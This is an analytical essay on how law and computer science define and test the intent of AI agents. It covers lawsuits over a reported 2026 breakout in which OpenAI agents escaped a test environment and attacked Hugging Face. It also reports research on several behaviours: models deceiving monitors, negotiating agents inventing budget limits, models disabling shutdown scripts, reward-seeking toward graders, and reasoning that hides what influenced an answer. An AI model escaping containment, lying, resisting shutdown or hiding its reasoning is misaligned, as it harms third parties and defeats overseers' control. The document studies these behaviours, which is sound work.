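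The most important pending case is about an attack that no human ordered. In July 2026, agents running on experimental OpenAI models broke out of a test environment and attacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. On 16 November, California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued OpenAI. His *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* dismisses talk of "rogue" AI as science fiction and blames the company's own decisions. Bonta alleges that OpenAI knowingly developed advanced models without the necessary safeguards and deliberately leaves out or removes protections during experiments. He also alleges that the attack was "entirely foreseeable" because the company used a flawed environment to test models it knew to be dangerous.

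These allegations cover several grades of fault. For example, the state alleges that OpenAI "ignored or missed" signs that agents had already escaped. Ignoring a sign one has noticed is close to recklessness, while missing it is at most negligence. The state may not have to choose between the two. As Xinhua reports in *California sues OpenAI over alleged cybersecurity failures* (2026), the suit relies on public nuisance and on the Unfair Competition Law, and seeks up to $2,500 from each defendant for every proven violation of that law. The law generally requires no proof of intent, but knowledge may matter more to the nuisance claim. In a 2017 case about lead paint, a California appeal court looked for evidence that the manufacturers had actually known of the hazard when they promoted the paint for use in homes.

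Bonta does use the language of intent about the models, saying that they "conceal and attempt to deceive monitors about their misbehavior" (quoted in Boone, 2026, *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack*). But he uses their conduct much as Mukherjee and Chang recommend, as evidence about the company. If OpenAI had seen its models deceive monitors, it had reason to expect that monitoring might fail. An OpenAI spokesperson replied that the suit singled out the company over a problem that every major AI laboratory has identified, and listed the safeguards and reports the company had produced since the attack. The court has not yet ruled on these arguments.

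Florida had already sued OpenAI and its chief executive, Sam Altman, on 1 June 2026. PPC Land's *Florida sues OpenAI and Sam Altman over ChatGPT public safety risks* (2026) lists claims including strict liability, negligence and fraudulent misrepresentation, so the state could succeed on some of them without proving what anybody knew. The Florida Attorney General's *Attorney General James Uthmeier files first nation state led lawsuit against OpenAI* focuses more on what the defendants knew, accusing OpenAI and Altman of disregarding repeated warnings from experts inside and outside the company.

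Judges who have ruled on such claims have also looked for a human or corporate state of mind. In *Mobley v. Workday* (2024), a job applicant said that screening tools made by Workday, a software company, had rejected him because of his race, age and disability. A federal judge in California let him argue that Workday had acted as the employers' agent and that its tools had an unlawful disparate impact. She dismissed his claim of intentional discrimination because he had not adequately alleged that Workday meant the tools to discriminate, and she did not consider whether the tools had a purpose of their own.

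*Garcia v. Character Technologies* (2025) followed the suicide of a 14-year-old who had become attached to a chatbot. The company argued that the chatbot was a neutral tool for users' expression and that its output was protected speech. A federal judge in Florida let the main claims go ahead. Gervais and Nay stress that the judge focused on whether the company's design choices had created an unreasonable risk, and did not treat the chatbot's lack of consciousness as decisive. They warn against reading too much into a ruling made before trial. The companies agreed to settle in January 2026, so no jury considered what they had known.

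Congress is considering rules that would depend less on anyone's intention. In October 2026 Representative Lori Trahan proposed the CLAIM Act, which would make it easier for third parties to sue AI developers (Wu, 2026, *Democrat rolls out AI liability proposal*). In November two Democrats and a Republican released an outline of the SAFE AI Act, which includes compulsory safety frameworks, incident reports and civil penalties for the developers of the most advanced models (Office of Congresswoman Sara Jacobs, 2026, *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation*). *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) ranks the discussion draft that followed as one of the two strongest AI bills so far.

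The draft would also make developers liable for their models' unintended actions against third parties. Under most legal rules about intent, the lack of it is a defence or at least reduces the penalty. But a developer could not avoid liability under the draft by proving that it never wanted its agent to lie to a seller or break into another company's servers. Proof that it had been careful might still protect it, depending on the wording that Congress adopts, if any.

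## Definitions of intent that can be computed

A law about a model's unintended actions is hard to apply without a way to tell them from its intended ones. The seller of the scheduling software has the same difficulty if he wants to know whether the dental chain's agent lied about the budget or misread an old file. A judge can leave the meaning of "intention" to the jurors' common sense, but a programmer testing for it has to know what to measure and how to combine the measurements. Computer scientists have proposed several definitions for this purpose, each requiring different information about the agent.

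### Requirements drawn from the law

*Definitions of intent suitable for algorithms* (Ashton, 2021) draws mainly on English and American criminal law. Ashton thought a definition borrowed from psychology or ethics would give programmers less protection in court. He drew up twelve requirements, some of which are obvious. For example, the agent must have had a choice, and it must have done something, since nobody intends to win the lottery without buying a ticket. Others settle points that a programmer could easily get wrong.

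One requirement for intent is foresight. An agent can intend a result only if it foresaw that its action might cause it, judged by the agent's own estimate, even if that estimate is wrong. The result need not be likely. Otherwise, a poor marksman who aims at his enemy from half a mile away and hits him would not count as having intended it. Intent must also not depend on success. If the police sell a bomber a fake bomb, the true chance of an explosion is zero, but he has the same intent as he would with a real bomb because he thinks it will go off.

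Anyone who intends an end also intends the steps needed to reach it. In 1960 an English court held that a man who bribed a mayor in order to expose corruption had still intended to corrupt a public official. This rule matters for machines that learn, because they often reach a goal by steps that nobody specified.

Under Ashton's definition, an agent directly intends a result if it could have acted differently, was able to observe or infer the result, foresaw that its action could cause the result, and aimed at the result. Because an aim can be hard to find, he lets an examiner infer one whenever the agent had another available action that it considered less likely to cause the result. This test counts too many results as intended. A delivery van is more likely to hit someone on the road than in its garage, so its driver would directly intend any accident that he foresaw as possible. Ashton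 recognises that a vehicle built to avoid intending harm under this test might never leave the garage. He defends the test by saying that courts already reason this way when a man aims a loaded gun at someone's head and fires. But courts infer an aim from that shot because it has hardly any other purpose, not merely because the man could have put the gun down.

Read literally, the shortcut would also make the deaths of the aircraft passengers directly intended, since leaving the bomb at home would have been safer for them. Ashton nevertheless treats those deaths as a case of oblique intent, which he defines separately. He puts the definition into mathematical form in *Extending counterfactual accounts of intent to include oblique intent* (2021). An agent that intends one result also obliquely intends a side effect if either of these is true:

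P(side effect, given the action) > C

P(side effect, given the action and the intended result) > C

P is the probability as the agent estimates it, and C is a level of confidence between 0 and 1. C would have to be close to 1 to match the "virtual certainty" of *Woollin*, but English judges have never given a figure.

The second condition covers the unreliable bomb. If the bomb has only a 1.5% chance of exploding, the first condition is not met. But if the owner's plan works and the insurer pays for a destroyed aircraft, the passengers are certainly dead, so the second condition is met whatever the value of C. This condition follows a definition the Law Commission drafted in 1993, which depends on what the defendant knew would happen if he succeeded in his purpose.

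The first condition is easy to apply because the examiner needs to know only that the agent intended something else, not what it was. Oddly, it also means that the owner in Ashton's model, who could have gone shopping instead, obliquely intends not to go shopping. A harder case is a father who throws his child from a burning house. He knows that the fall will seriously injure the child but that the fire would kill them. One legal scholar proposed an exception for people whose purpose is to avoid the harm in question. Ashton's formula has no clear equivalent, so the father's defence would have to come from another rule.

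Ashton also considers intentions about the future, such as those of an agent with a fixed policy of committing a crime whenever certain circumstances arise. He suggests that deploying such an agent could already count as an attempt. That seems doubtful under English law, where an attempt requires more than preparation, because the agent may have done nothing towards the crime until the circumstances arise. The policy is still better evidence of a conditional intention than prosecutors can usually get from a person.

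### Whether the agent would have chosen differently

*Towards Formal Definitions of Blameworthiness, Intention, and Moral Responsibility* (Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner, 2018) starts from a causal model, which is a set of variables and equations that define how each variable depends on the others. One of its examples is the trolley problem. A runaway trolley will kill five people unless a bystander pulls a lever that diverts it to a side track, where it will kill one man. The variable A is 1 if the bystander pulls the lever and 0 if he does not. O₁ is 1 if the five die, and O₂ is 1 if the one man dies. The equations are O₁ = 1 − A and O₂ = A. An examiner can override an equation, for example by setting O₂ to 1 whatever the bystander does, and work out what would follow.

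The definition also requires the agent's beliefs, expressed as probabilities, and its utility function, which gives each possible outcome a number for how good it is by the agent's own standards. Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner assume that the agent chooses the action with the highest expected utility, the average utility of the possible outcomes weighted by their probabilities. Roughly, an agent intends a result if it would have acted differently had its action made no difference to that result.

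This explains why many people judge pulling the lever more harshly in a variant called the loop, where the side track rejoins the main track ahead of the five and the trolley stops only because it hits the man. Suppose the man will die in the same way whatever the bystander does. In the ordinary version, the bystander still has to pull the lever to save the five, so the man's death is a side effect. In the loop, the collision with the man would stop the trolley anyway, so the bystander has no reason to pull the lever. He therefore intends the man's death as a means.

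The full definition has two stages. The agent must first intend to affect a variable, such as what a burglar takes from a house. It then intends a particular value of that variable only if the value is possible and no other possible value would be better for the agent. Ashton notes that the last condition is extreme. Under it, a burglar who hopes for diamonds but gets silver would not have intended to take the silver.

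Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner define blame separately from intention. An agent is more to blame for a result the more its action raised the probability of that result compared with an alternative, and less to blame if the alternative would have required a large sacrifice. A man who could have saved a stranger only by giving up his own life deserves little blame for the death. Under their definition of intention, the aircraft bomber does not intend to kill the passengers, but he can still be highly blameworthy for their deaths.

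### Guaranteeing the outcome

Ward, MacDermott and colleagues (2024), in *The Reasons that Agents Act*, kept the causal model and corrected the definition. Under their definition, an agent intended to cause an outcome if some other action would have been just as good for the agent had the outcome been guaranteed anyway. This resembles the same-decision test that the Ohio school board had to meet, except that it removes the need to produce the outcome instead of removing a reason for the decision.

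In their main example, Bob burns down his garage to collect the insurance, and the fire also destroys Alice's car, as he knew it would. Suppose the insurer pays $50,000 and the garage is worth $20,000 to Bob (both figures are invented). Burning the garage gains him $30,000, and leaving it alone gains him nothing. If the insurer were certain to pay whether or not he burned it, Bob could keep the garage and gain $50,000. He would then choose not to burn it, so he intended to get the insurance money. If the car were certain to be destroyed whether or not he burned the garage, leaving the garage alone would still gain him nothing. He would still choose to burn it, so he did not intend to destroy the car.

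This definition covers only direct intent, the "because of" in *Feeney*. An English jury could still find oblique intent towards the car.

The same test covers means. Ward and colleagues describe a robot that has to get beans, operate an espresso machine and avoid being switched off in order to fetch coffee. The robot could skip any of these steps that was certain to happen anyway, so it intends all of them, including staying switched on. Intent also depends on the agent's beliefs. In another example, Louis is driving to his uncle's house to kill him when he nervously loses control of the car and runs over a pedestrian, who turns out to be the uncle. Louis wanted his uncle dead and caused his death, but he did not intend to kill him by running over the pedestrian, because he did not know the pedestrian was his uncle.

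An agent may also have several reasons, none of which would be enough alone. Alice gives to charity because she wants to help people, to look good to her friends and to get a tax deduction, and she would keep her money if she got only one of these benefits. The donation also signs her up for a newsletter. To deal with such cases, the formal definition asks for the smallest set of outcomes that would make another choice just as good if they were all guaranteed. The newsletter drops out because guaranteeing it adds nothing. In a slightly simplified notation, the condition is:

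E(U | π) ≤ E(U | π̂, with Y fixed in W)

| Symbol | Meaning |
|---|---|
| π | The policy the agent followed |
| π̂ | An alternative policy, from a set of policies the agent could have followed |
| U | The agent's total utility |
| E | The expected value, or average weighted by probability |
| Y | A set of variables that includes the outcome in question |
| W | The settings in which the examiner guarantees each variable in Y. A setting is one way in which everything left to chance could turn out |
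| Y fixed in W | In those settings, each variable in Y takes the value it would have had under π |

The left side is what the agent expected from its actual policy, and the right side is what it would have expected from the alternative with the chosen outcomes guaranteed. Y and W must both be small enough that the condition would fail if the examiner removed any variable or setting. The agent intentionally caused the outcome in a particular setting if the outcome is in Y and the examiner had to guarantee it in that setting.

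A video recommender provides a numerical example of this. Half its viewers prefer comedy and half prefer drama, and its input includes each viewer's preference. It can show comedy, drama or addictive content. Viewers watch only addictive content and content that matches their preference. The recommender's reward is 1 if the viewer watches and 0 otherwise.

| Policy | Comedy fan | Drama fan | Average | Average if the drama fan is certain to watch |
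|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always show addictive content | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Match the viewer's preference | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Always show comedy | 1 | 0 | 0.5 | 1 |
| Always show drama | 0 | 1 | 0.5 | 0.5 |

If the recommender always shows addictive content, it earns 1. If it always showed comedy, it would earn only 0.5 on average, because drama fans would not watch. If drama fans were certain to watch anyway, comedy would also earn 1, so the recommender intentionally causes drama fans to watch by showing addictive content. Comedy fans need no such guarantee in this comparison because they would watch comedy, but comparing addictive content with drama shows in the same way that the recommender intentionally causes them to watch too.

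Suppose that a viewer sometimes falls asleep with the app running, which earns the recommender even more, and that nothing it shows makes this more or less likely. Under Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner's definition, the recommender intends only this outcome, because it is the best possible one, even though the recommender cannot influence it. It does not intend the ordinary watching that explains its choice. Under Ward and colleagues' definition, the recommender does intend the ordinary watching, and does not intend the viewer to fall asleep. They prove that if an agent intentionally causes an outcome, its decision is an actual cause of that outcome in its own model of the world.

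The result still depends on which alternatives and variables the examiner includes. If the only alternative is to match the viewer's preference, that already earns 1 without any outcome being guaranteed, so the recommender does not intend anyone to watch. The example has no variable for whether the viewer is hooked, so an examiner can't ask whether the recommender intended that. If the examiner added one as a step between the addictive content and the watching, hooking the drama fan would count as an intended means.

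### Inferring intent from changes in behaviour

An examiner usually can't read an agent's beliefs or utility function. Ward and colleagues therefore offer a behavioural version, which requires neither. The examiner guarantees the outcome in the agent's real environment and sees whether the agent changes its policy:

Γ(M) ≠ Γ(M′)

M is the original environment, M′ is the same environment with the outcome guaranteed, and Γ gives the policy the agent adopts in each. As before, the examiner should guarantee as little as possible.

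They apply this to agents trained to play CoinRun, a video game in which the player runs past obstacles to collect a coin. During training, one agent always found the coin at the far right of the level. When researchers put a coin directly in front of it, it still ran to the far right, so getting the coin was not, by itself, its reason for running there. Another agent, trained with coins in many places, changed course when the coin moved. The coin may still have been one of several reasons for the first agent's behavior, because it was not feasible to check every combination of outcomes and rule this out.

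The behavioural version gives the same answers as the original definition under two conditions. The agent must be robustly optimal, meaning it adopts the best possible policy after every change to its environment. It must also choose a policy over the alternative only if that policy earns strictly more.

The first condition is very demanding because the agent would have to respond perfectly to situations it had never met, which requires something close to a correct causal model of its world. It would also have to notice when its situation changed. If the insurer has already decided to pay Bob but has not told him, he will still burn down the garage, and an observer might wrongly conclude that he did not do it for the money.

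The second condition requires the recommender to switch to comedy when comedy and addictive content bring it the same reward, as they do once the drama fans are certain to watch. Without this condition, the recommender might keep showing addictive content because nothing rewards it for changing, and the examiner would then miss its intention. However, trained systems have no general reason to switch when the rewards are equal.

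The test can also attribute intent too broadly. A thermostat turns off the heating if something else keeps the room warm, so it counts as behaviourally intending to warm the room. Ward and colleagues accept that their definition covers a very broad range of systems, and say it is more appropriate for systems that behave more like rational agents. Researchers have also tried the test on language models, which raises the problem of deciding when a differently worded answer counts as a different policy.

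### Measuring a policy against the best and worst

Cano Córdoba, Judson and colleagues (2023), in *Analyzing Intentional Behavior in Autonomous Agents under Uncertainty*, assume that the examiner has the agent's complete policy and an accurate model of its environment, but knows nothing about its beliefs or goals. The model is a Markov decision process, which lists the possible states of the world, the actions available, and the probability that each action leads from one state to another. The examiner picks an event, such as a collision, and uses a program called a model checker to calculate three probabilities for each state s:

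- P_max, the chance of the event under the policy most likely to cause it
- P_min, the chance under the policy least likely to cause it
- P_π, the chance under the agent's own policy

Two measures follow from these. The scope of agency, σ, is how much difference the agent could have made. The intention quotient, ρ, is where the agent's policy falls between the two extremes.

σ(s) = P_max − P_min

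ρ(s) = (P_π − P_min) ÷ (P_max − P_min)

Suppose that a car approaching a pedestrian could have anything from a 10% to a 90% chance of hitting him, depending on how it drives, and that its policy gives a 70% chance. Its scope of agency is 0.8 and its intention quotient is 0.75. A second later the car is on ice, where the range is only 80% to 90% and its policy gives 88%. The quotient has risen to 0.8, but the scope has fallen to 0.1, so the second quotient is weak evidence about the policy.

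For a whole trace, the scope of agency is the average over its states. The intention quotient is also an average, but it gives more weight to the states where the agent had more influence:

ρ(trace) = Σ σ(s)ρ(s) ÷ Σ σ(s)

For the two moments above, this gives a quotient of about 0.76 and a scope of 0.45. Cano Córdoba and colleagues treat a quotient of at least 0.75 as evidence of intentional behaviour and one of 0.25 or less as evidence against it, but only if the scope is at least 0.5. Otherwise, as in this example, they draw no conclusion.

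The method was tested on a simulated accident in which a car drives along a slippery road towards a crossing where a parked truck blocks its view. A pedestrian steps out and the car hits him. On this trace the intention quotient was 0.73, close to the upper threshold, but the scope of agency was only 0.18. The car could have done so little to change the outcome that its driving was poor evidence of whether it intended to hit him.

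The researchers then varied the circumstances. They changed where and how slippery the road was, how cautious the pedestrian was, and whether the truck was there, while keeping the movements of the car and the pedestrian the same. They added five such traces at a time and averaged the results over five runs:

| Traces examined | Intention quotient | Scope of agency |
|---|---|---|
| 1 (the accident itself) | 0.73 | 0.18 |
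| 6 | 0.78 | 0.33 |
| 11 | 0.81 | 0.44 |
| 16 | 0.83 | 0.48 |
| 21 | 0.84 | 0.50 |

With 21 traces both measures reached their thresholds, and the method classified the car's behaviour as intentional. The researchers could check this answer because they had written the policy themselves. As Cano Córdoba (2025), in *Towards Responsible AI*, his doctoral thesis, explains, they had programmed the car to drive to the end of the street and hit the pedestrian if it got the chance. They put two other policies through the same procedure:

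| Policy | Traces examined | Intention quotient | Scope of agency | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hits the pedestrian if it gets the chance | 21 | 0.86 | 0.52 | Intentional |
| Ignores the pedestrian | 100 | 0.53 | 0.64 | No conclusion |
| Drives cautiously | 26 | 0.14 | 0.50 | Not intentional |

The first policy, the one from the accident, has slightly different figures from those above, presumably because the variations are random samples. On the original trace, it was almost impossible to tell the three policies apart with any confidence. As with the two salvage robots, the difference appeared only in situations where the policies would act differently. The experiment is a useful demonstration, but it tested only three artificial drivers in one street, and Cano Córdoba notes that nobody has yet compared the measure with human judgements of intent.

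### What the scores leave out

A high quotient does not distinguish an aim from a side effect. If Bob's fire is certain to destroy both the garage and Alice's car, and neither would burn otherwise, his policy makes both losses as likely as any policy could, so his quotient is 1 for both the insurance money and the car. An examiner could distinguish them by varying the facts, but would have to think of the right variation, such as moving the car. If Alice had parked in the next street, Bob would still have burned his garage but would not have gone looking for her car, so his quotient for the car would have fallen to zero.

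The method also leaves out what the agent believes. Cano Córdoba imagines a self-driving car whose faulty camera confuses 30 and 80, so that it drives at 80 km/h where the limit is 30. Its policy looks like deliberate speeding in slow zones, although it is trying to obey the signs. He argues that the method is still useful because the danger to other road users is the same. That is true, but an engineer would also want to know whether to repair the camera or retrain the driver. If the camera also mistakes 80 for 30, testing the car where the limit is 80 would help tell the two apart, because this car would drive at 30 and a deliberate speeder would not.

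Beliefs cause a more serious problem in the collision itself. The evidence against the first car comes largely from variations in which it had more control, such as a drier road or no truck. These show that its policy is to hit pedestrians when it can. But in the actual collision the truck blocked its view, so it may have hit this pedestrian before detecting him. It would then be like Louis, who wanted to kill his uncle and did so by accident. The quotient is evidence of what the policy tends to do, but a murder charge requires an intention behind the particular act.

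The choice of comparison policies can also change the result. Cano Córdoba and colleagues excluded policies that stop the car when no pedestrian is within 15 metres, because comparing a normal driver with one who hardly moves would be unfair. Suppose a car has a 50% chance of a collision, the worst policy has 90%, and the most careful acceptable policy has 40%. The quotient is 0.2, which counts as evidence against intent. If the examiner also allows a policy of staying parked, with no chance of a collision, the quotient rises to 0.56 even though the car's behaviour is the same.

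Cano Córdoba calls the experiment's thresholds reasonable but arbitrary, and suggests adjusting them to the standard of proof. But a quotient of 0.75 does not mean a 75% chance that the agent intended the event. Turning the score into a probability would require testing the method on many policies whose aims were already known. The procedure also checks the totals after each batch of traces and stops as soon as they cross the thresholds, which gives a borderline policy repeated chances to cross them.

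Cano Córdoba also proposes treating a middling quotient as a sign of recklessness or negligence, since the driver who ignored the pedestrian scored 0.53. An agent that was trying to hit the pedestrian but drove badly, or was balancing that aim against another goal, could get the same score. A program that never takes account of the pedestrian's position might only be negligent, because it is unaware of the risk.

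All these calculations depend on the model of the environment. The simulated street has about 120,000 states, and the car has three possible actions and a top speed of five metres per second. Real streets are far more complicated. Small details matter even in the simulation. The published formula counts a collision whenever the car and the pedestrian are within five metres of each other along *either* axis, even if they are at opposite ends of the street. This is probably a misprint for *both* axes, but an examiner who used the formula as written would measure the wrong event. Modern agents are usually neural networks, so the examiner would first have to translate the relevant part of the agent's behaviour into a policy over the model's states.

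### Agents that do not plan, and intentions that last

Most of these definitions describe an agent that compares possible futures, which many trained agents do not do. In model-free reinforcement learning, an agent learns which actions have tended to earn rewards but does not learn to predict what they will cause. *Model-Free RL Agents Demonstrate System 1-Like Intentionality* (2025) considers whether such an agent could still meet the legal philosopher Antony Duff's definition of intent. Under that definition, a person intends a result if he wants it, believes that his action might bring it about, and acts because of that belief.

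None of this explicitly requires planning. An agent that earns more reward for one result than for others could be said to want it, and training makes the agent more likely to choose the actions that produced that result. The paper acknowledges that belief is the difficulty, because an agent with no model of the world does not know whether it can reach the result from its current state. Ashton's requirement of foresight raises the same problem. Ward and colleagues' behavioural test avoids it because the test measures only whether the agent changes its policy, but the test is guaranteed to match a subjective intention only for agents that adapt perfectly.

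*Ethical Implications of Training Deceptive AI* (2026) applies Ward and colleagues' definition to the design of a system, so that an outcome is intentional if causing it is the reason for the system's architecture. This works for a model that researchers deliberately train to deceive people. But if the developer of the dental chain's negotiator had wanted it to be honest, the definition would not count its lie about a budget cap as intentional, because the lie would not be part of the reason for the design.

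A decision-based test also gives little information about how long an intention lasts. Cano Córdoba's thesis adds a measure of commitment. An agent is committed to an outcome if, from some point in the trace onwards, its intention quotient stays high while the outcome is possible but not yet almost certain. A committed agent may therefore give up once success becomes too unlikely, much as a person would.

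*When Intelligence Becomes Agency* (2026) defines an intention as a standing commitment, held within the agent, with a condition that determines when it should remain in force. The commitment can stay inactive until it is relevant. If a developer built an agent this way, an examiner could look up its intentions in its stored state instead of inferring them from its choices. But the paper also describes "inert intent", a commitment that rarely affects behaviour because the agent does not recognise when it is relevant. An agent could therefore have a stored commitment to check every figure before quoting it, and still invent a budget cap because it did not recognise that the commitment applied.

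## Evidence about an AI agent's intent

The seller of the scheduling software still has to find out whether the dental chain's agent lied or misread a file. An examiner can look at what the agent did, run it again with one fact changed, or study its written reasoning and the activity inside its network. Courts have always relied on conduct, and written reasoning somewhat resembles a confession. But no court has been able to put a human defendant back in the same situation with one fact changed.

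### What the agent did

Gervais and Nay ran two experiments to see whether agents behave in ways that courts treat as signs of purpose. In the first, they told an agent to set up a web server that checks who its users are, then introduced failures: missing software, files the agent couldn't open, another program occupying the server's connection, and settings that became corrupted while the agent was working. They ran 50 trials, randomly varying the order and severity of the failures.

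The agent never switched to a different goal. It hardly ever repeated a command that had failed, and usually tried something else, such as another programming language. When it gave up, it named the obstacle and did not substitute an easier task. In several of these trials it had written complete code that the sabotaged environment could not run. Gervais and Nay compare this to an attempted crime that fails for reasons outside the criminal's control, where the failure does not show that he lacked the purpose. The agent succeeded more often when all four kinds of failure occurred together than when the failures were mild. Gervais and Nay think that hopeless conditions forced it to abandon its first approach, while milder ones led it to keep patching that approach.

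This kind of persistence makes it unlikely that the server was an accident. The agent never changed its goal in fifty trials, but the true rate of change could still be as high as about 6%. A larger problem is that the agent had no reason to change, since its instructions named one goal and no trial rewarded it for pursuing another. A simple script that tries ten ways of starting a server would never change its goal either. The trials also cannot show whether the agent was aiming for a working server or for a good mark from whoever checks its work, because it would keep trying to build the server in either case.

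The second experiment consisted of 100 negotiations over a software licence. Gervais and Nay told one agent to minimise cost, keep its options open and get access to the source code. They told the other to maximise revenue, protect its intellectual property and ensure compliance. Neither had a model contract or a list of tactics. Every negotiation ended in agreement, usually in less than half the rounds allowed. The agents made extreme opening demands, presented concessions as favours to be returned, and cited budget ceilings and cost constraints that were not in their instructions.

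Gervais and Nay call these misrepresentations consistent but do not say in how many of the 100 sessions they occurred. They regard the misrepresentations as a predictable result of giving an agent a goal and the freedom to pursue it. A false budget limit is useful to a buyer, so it is unlikely to be random. But most buyers in the texts language models learn from have budgets, so an agent asked to play a buyer may invent one as a detail of the role, without working out what it would gain. The transcript would look the same whether the agent invented the limit to gain an advantage or only to fill out the role.

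Claude Code, a coding agent made by the AI company Anthropic, built and ran both experiments and made the first assessment of the results, with little human steering. Gervais and Nay present this as further evidence of how much agents can do alone. It is also a reason for caution, because whether an agent has changed its goal or only its method is a matter of judgement, and a similar system made that judgement first. Nay heads Norm Ai, a company that sells legal AI, so he has a commercial interest in how the law treats such systems.

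Chiappetta and Mahari (2026), in *Intentionality is a Design Decision*, propose turning conduct into a score. An evaluator gives a system 0 to 4 points for each of five qualities: purpose, foresight, volition (starting things without a prompt), commitment over time, and coherence between means and ends. The average determines its level:

| Average score | Level of intentionality |
|---|---|
| Below 1.0 | 0 |
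| 1.0 to below 2.0 | 1 |
| 2.0 to below 3.0 | 2 |
| 3.0 to below 3.6 | 3 |
| 3.6 or more | 4 |

In their example, an imaginary system that drafts and revises contracts with little supervision scores about 3.0, so they would require a lawyer to approve important clauses. They call the score a proposal, not a validated benchmark. Nobody has established that different evaluators would give the same system the same points, and a system might behave differently when someone is scoring it.

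The average can also obscure a lack of foresight, which matters in law because an agent cannot intend a result that it did not foresee as possible. A system with no foresight and full marks for everything else still scores 3.2, on the second-highest level. The score also describes a system only in general. A regulator could use a negotiator's level to decide how closely to supervise it, but a level-3 negotiator can still misread a file, so the level would give the seller very little information about the $120,000 cap.

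### Running the agent again

An examiner who has a copy of the dental chain's agent can test the two explanations directly. Each predicts a different response when the agent's situation changes:

| Change | If the agent misread an old planning document | If it made up the cap to lower the price |
|---|---|---|
| Remove the document | The cap disappears | The cap remains |
| Make clear that no argument can lower the price | The cap may remain | The cap disappears |
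| State that the board has set no cap | The cap disappears | The cap may remain |

Language models usually involve some randomness, so one run of each version is not enough. Suppose the agent claims a cap in 40 of 100 runs of the original negotiation, 38 of 100 without the document, and 3 of 100 when the price cannot move. The claim then depends heavily on the chance of a lower price and very little on the document. These results are much better evidence than the original message, but they describe what the agent tends to do, and it could still have misread the file in the negotiation at issue.

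Ward and colleagues tried their behavioural test on GPT-4, a language model OpenAI released in 2023. They added a sentence to the prompt that guaranteed the outcome they suspected the model of intending. In one case, however, the added sentence itself changed what the model was willing to do, so the change in its answer was not reliable evidence of its aim.

This problem affects any test that changes a fact by describing it. Suppose a landlord's assistant agrees to write a harsh letter to a tenant, and the examiner then adds that the tenant has already decided to leave. If the assistant now refuses, it may be because it wanted the tenant out and no longer needs the letter. Or the added sentence may have made the letter look like pointless cruelty, which the assistant avoids for other reasons. The examiner can partly distinguish these explanations by wording the new fact in several ways, and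 by adding other sentences that make the letter look equally cruel without making it unnecessary.

The same method has helped to settle an argument about motive. In 2025 Palisade Research, a nonprofit that studies dangerous AI behaviour, reported that some models prevented their own shutdown. While working through simple maths problems, a model received a notice that requesting the next one would cause its computer to shut down. Its instructions were to allow this, but in some runs it disabled the shutdown script and carried on. Self-preservation was a plausible motive.

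In *Self-preservation or Instruction Ambiguity?* (2025), Senthooran Rajamanoharan and Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind examined another explanation, that the model had been told to finish the problems and to allow a shutdown, but not which mattered more. In its written reasoning, Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro treated the problems as its main job and the shutdown as an obstacle to finishing them. When Rajamanoharan and Nanda added that allowing the shutdown took priority even if work remained unfinished, Gemini and two OpenAI models, o3 and o4-mini, stopped resisting.

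Under Ward and colleagues' definition, the models that disabled the script probably intended to stay on, whatever their further reason, just as the coffee robot does. The dispute was about that further reason. The result is good evidence that the behaviour can be explained without anything as strong as a wish to survive. It does not rule out a weak preference for staying on, since a model that had one but gave more weight to clear orders would also have complied. A more direct test would keep the original instructions but guarantee that another program would finish the maths problems. A model that cared only about finishing the problems would then have no reason to disable the script.

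The finding also did not hold for every model and prompt. *Shutdown Resistance in Large Language Models*, a fuller paper Palisade published that September, found that several models, including Grok 4 and GPT-5, sometimes interfered with shutdown even when explicitly told not to. How often they did so depended on how clear the instruction was, where in the prompt it appeared, and how strongly the prompt evoked the model's own survival. The reason for resisting shutdown may therefore differ between models, or between settings for the same model.

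Newer tests change what a model believes without stating the new information in the prompt. In *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, a joint project of OpenAI and the safety lab Apollo Research, Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026) looked for models that care about pleasing whatever grades them. Such models are hard to identify from ordinary conduct, because during training a model usually earns a good grade by doing the task. To separate pleasing the grader from doing the task, the researchers trained models on invented documents about what the grader likes and what some other authority, such as users or the law, likes (vigji, 2026, *Does RLVR make Olmo a reward seeker?*). They then measured whose preferences each model followed.

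Suppose one copy of a model learns that its grader likes short answers and users like long ones, and another copy learns the opposite. If the first copy starts to write short answers and the second long ones, both are following the grader. The researchers repeated the procedure on versions of a model saved at different stages of reinforcement learning, in which a model practises tasks and receives rewards, to see whether its tendency to follow the grader or users changed during training.

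The blogger vigji tried to reproduce the shift on Olmo 3, an open model whose developers have published versions from before and after reinforcement learning, and did not find it. This is modest evidence, because it was one attempt on one model, made during a training course, and a negative result counts only if the model absorbed the invented documents. But outsiders can repeat the test, which they cannot do with a jury's finding about a courier. Unlike changing a prompt, teaching a model new beliefs alters the model, so the examiner also has to show that findings about the altered copy apply to the original.

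A rerun can also mislead if the agent recognises it as a test. A negotiating agent that notices unusually tidy files and a seller with no surname may quote the true budget every time. Examiners reduce this risk by replaying the recorded situation with as few changes as possible.

### What the agent wrote

Many language models write out their reasoning before they answer or act. If the dental chain's agent had written that the real limit was $200,000 but that claiming $120,000 would get a better deal, the seller would have little need for an experiment to show intent. But such text, like a confession, should still be checked against other evidence.

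Anthropic's *Reasoning models don't always say what they think* (2025) describes one way to do this. The researchers asked models multiple-choice questions with and without a hint, such as a remark that a Stanford professor favoured a certain answer. If a model switched to the hinted answer when given the hint, they knew the hint had influenced it, and they checked whether its reasoning mentioned the hint. Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned it in 25% of these cases and DeepSeek R1 in 39%. When the models didn't mention the hint, they typically gave other grounds for the answer.

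The researchers also trained models in settings where a hint pointed to a wrong answer that earned a reward. The models learned to choose that answer more than 99% of the time, but in most of these settings they mentioned the hint in fewer than 2% of cases. An examiner who read only the reasoning would have found elaborate arguments for wrong answers and no sign that the hint had led to them.

These figures apply to short hints that a model can use without working anything out. Later in 2025, researchers at METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, tested hints that took several steps to use, and the models nearly always wrote the steps down. In December, Guan and colleagues at OpenAI tested how well monitors could detect misbehaviour in a range of settings. Monitors that read the model's reasoning did much better than those that saw only its actions and final answers, and longer reasoning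 was generally easier to monitor. Written reasoning is therefore more trustworthy as evidence of a complicated plan than of a small bias. A made-up budget cap may be closer to a small bias, since an agent can produce the figure in a single step.

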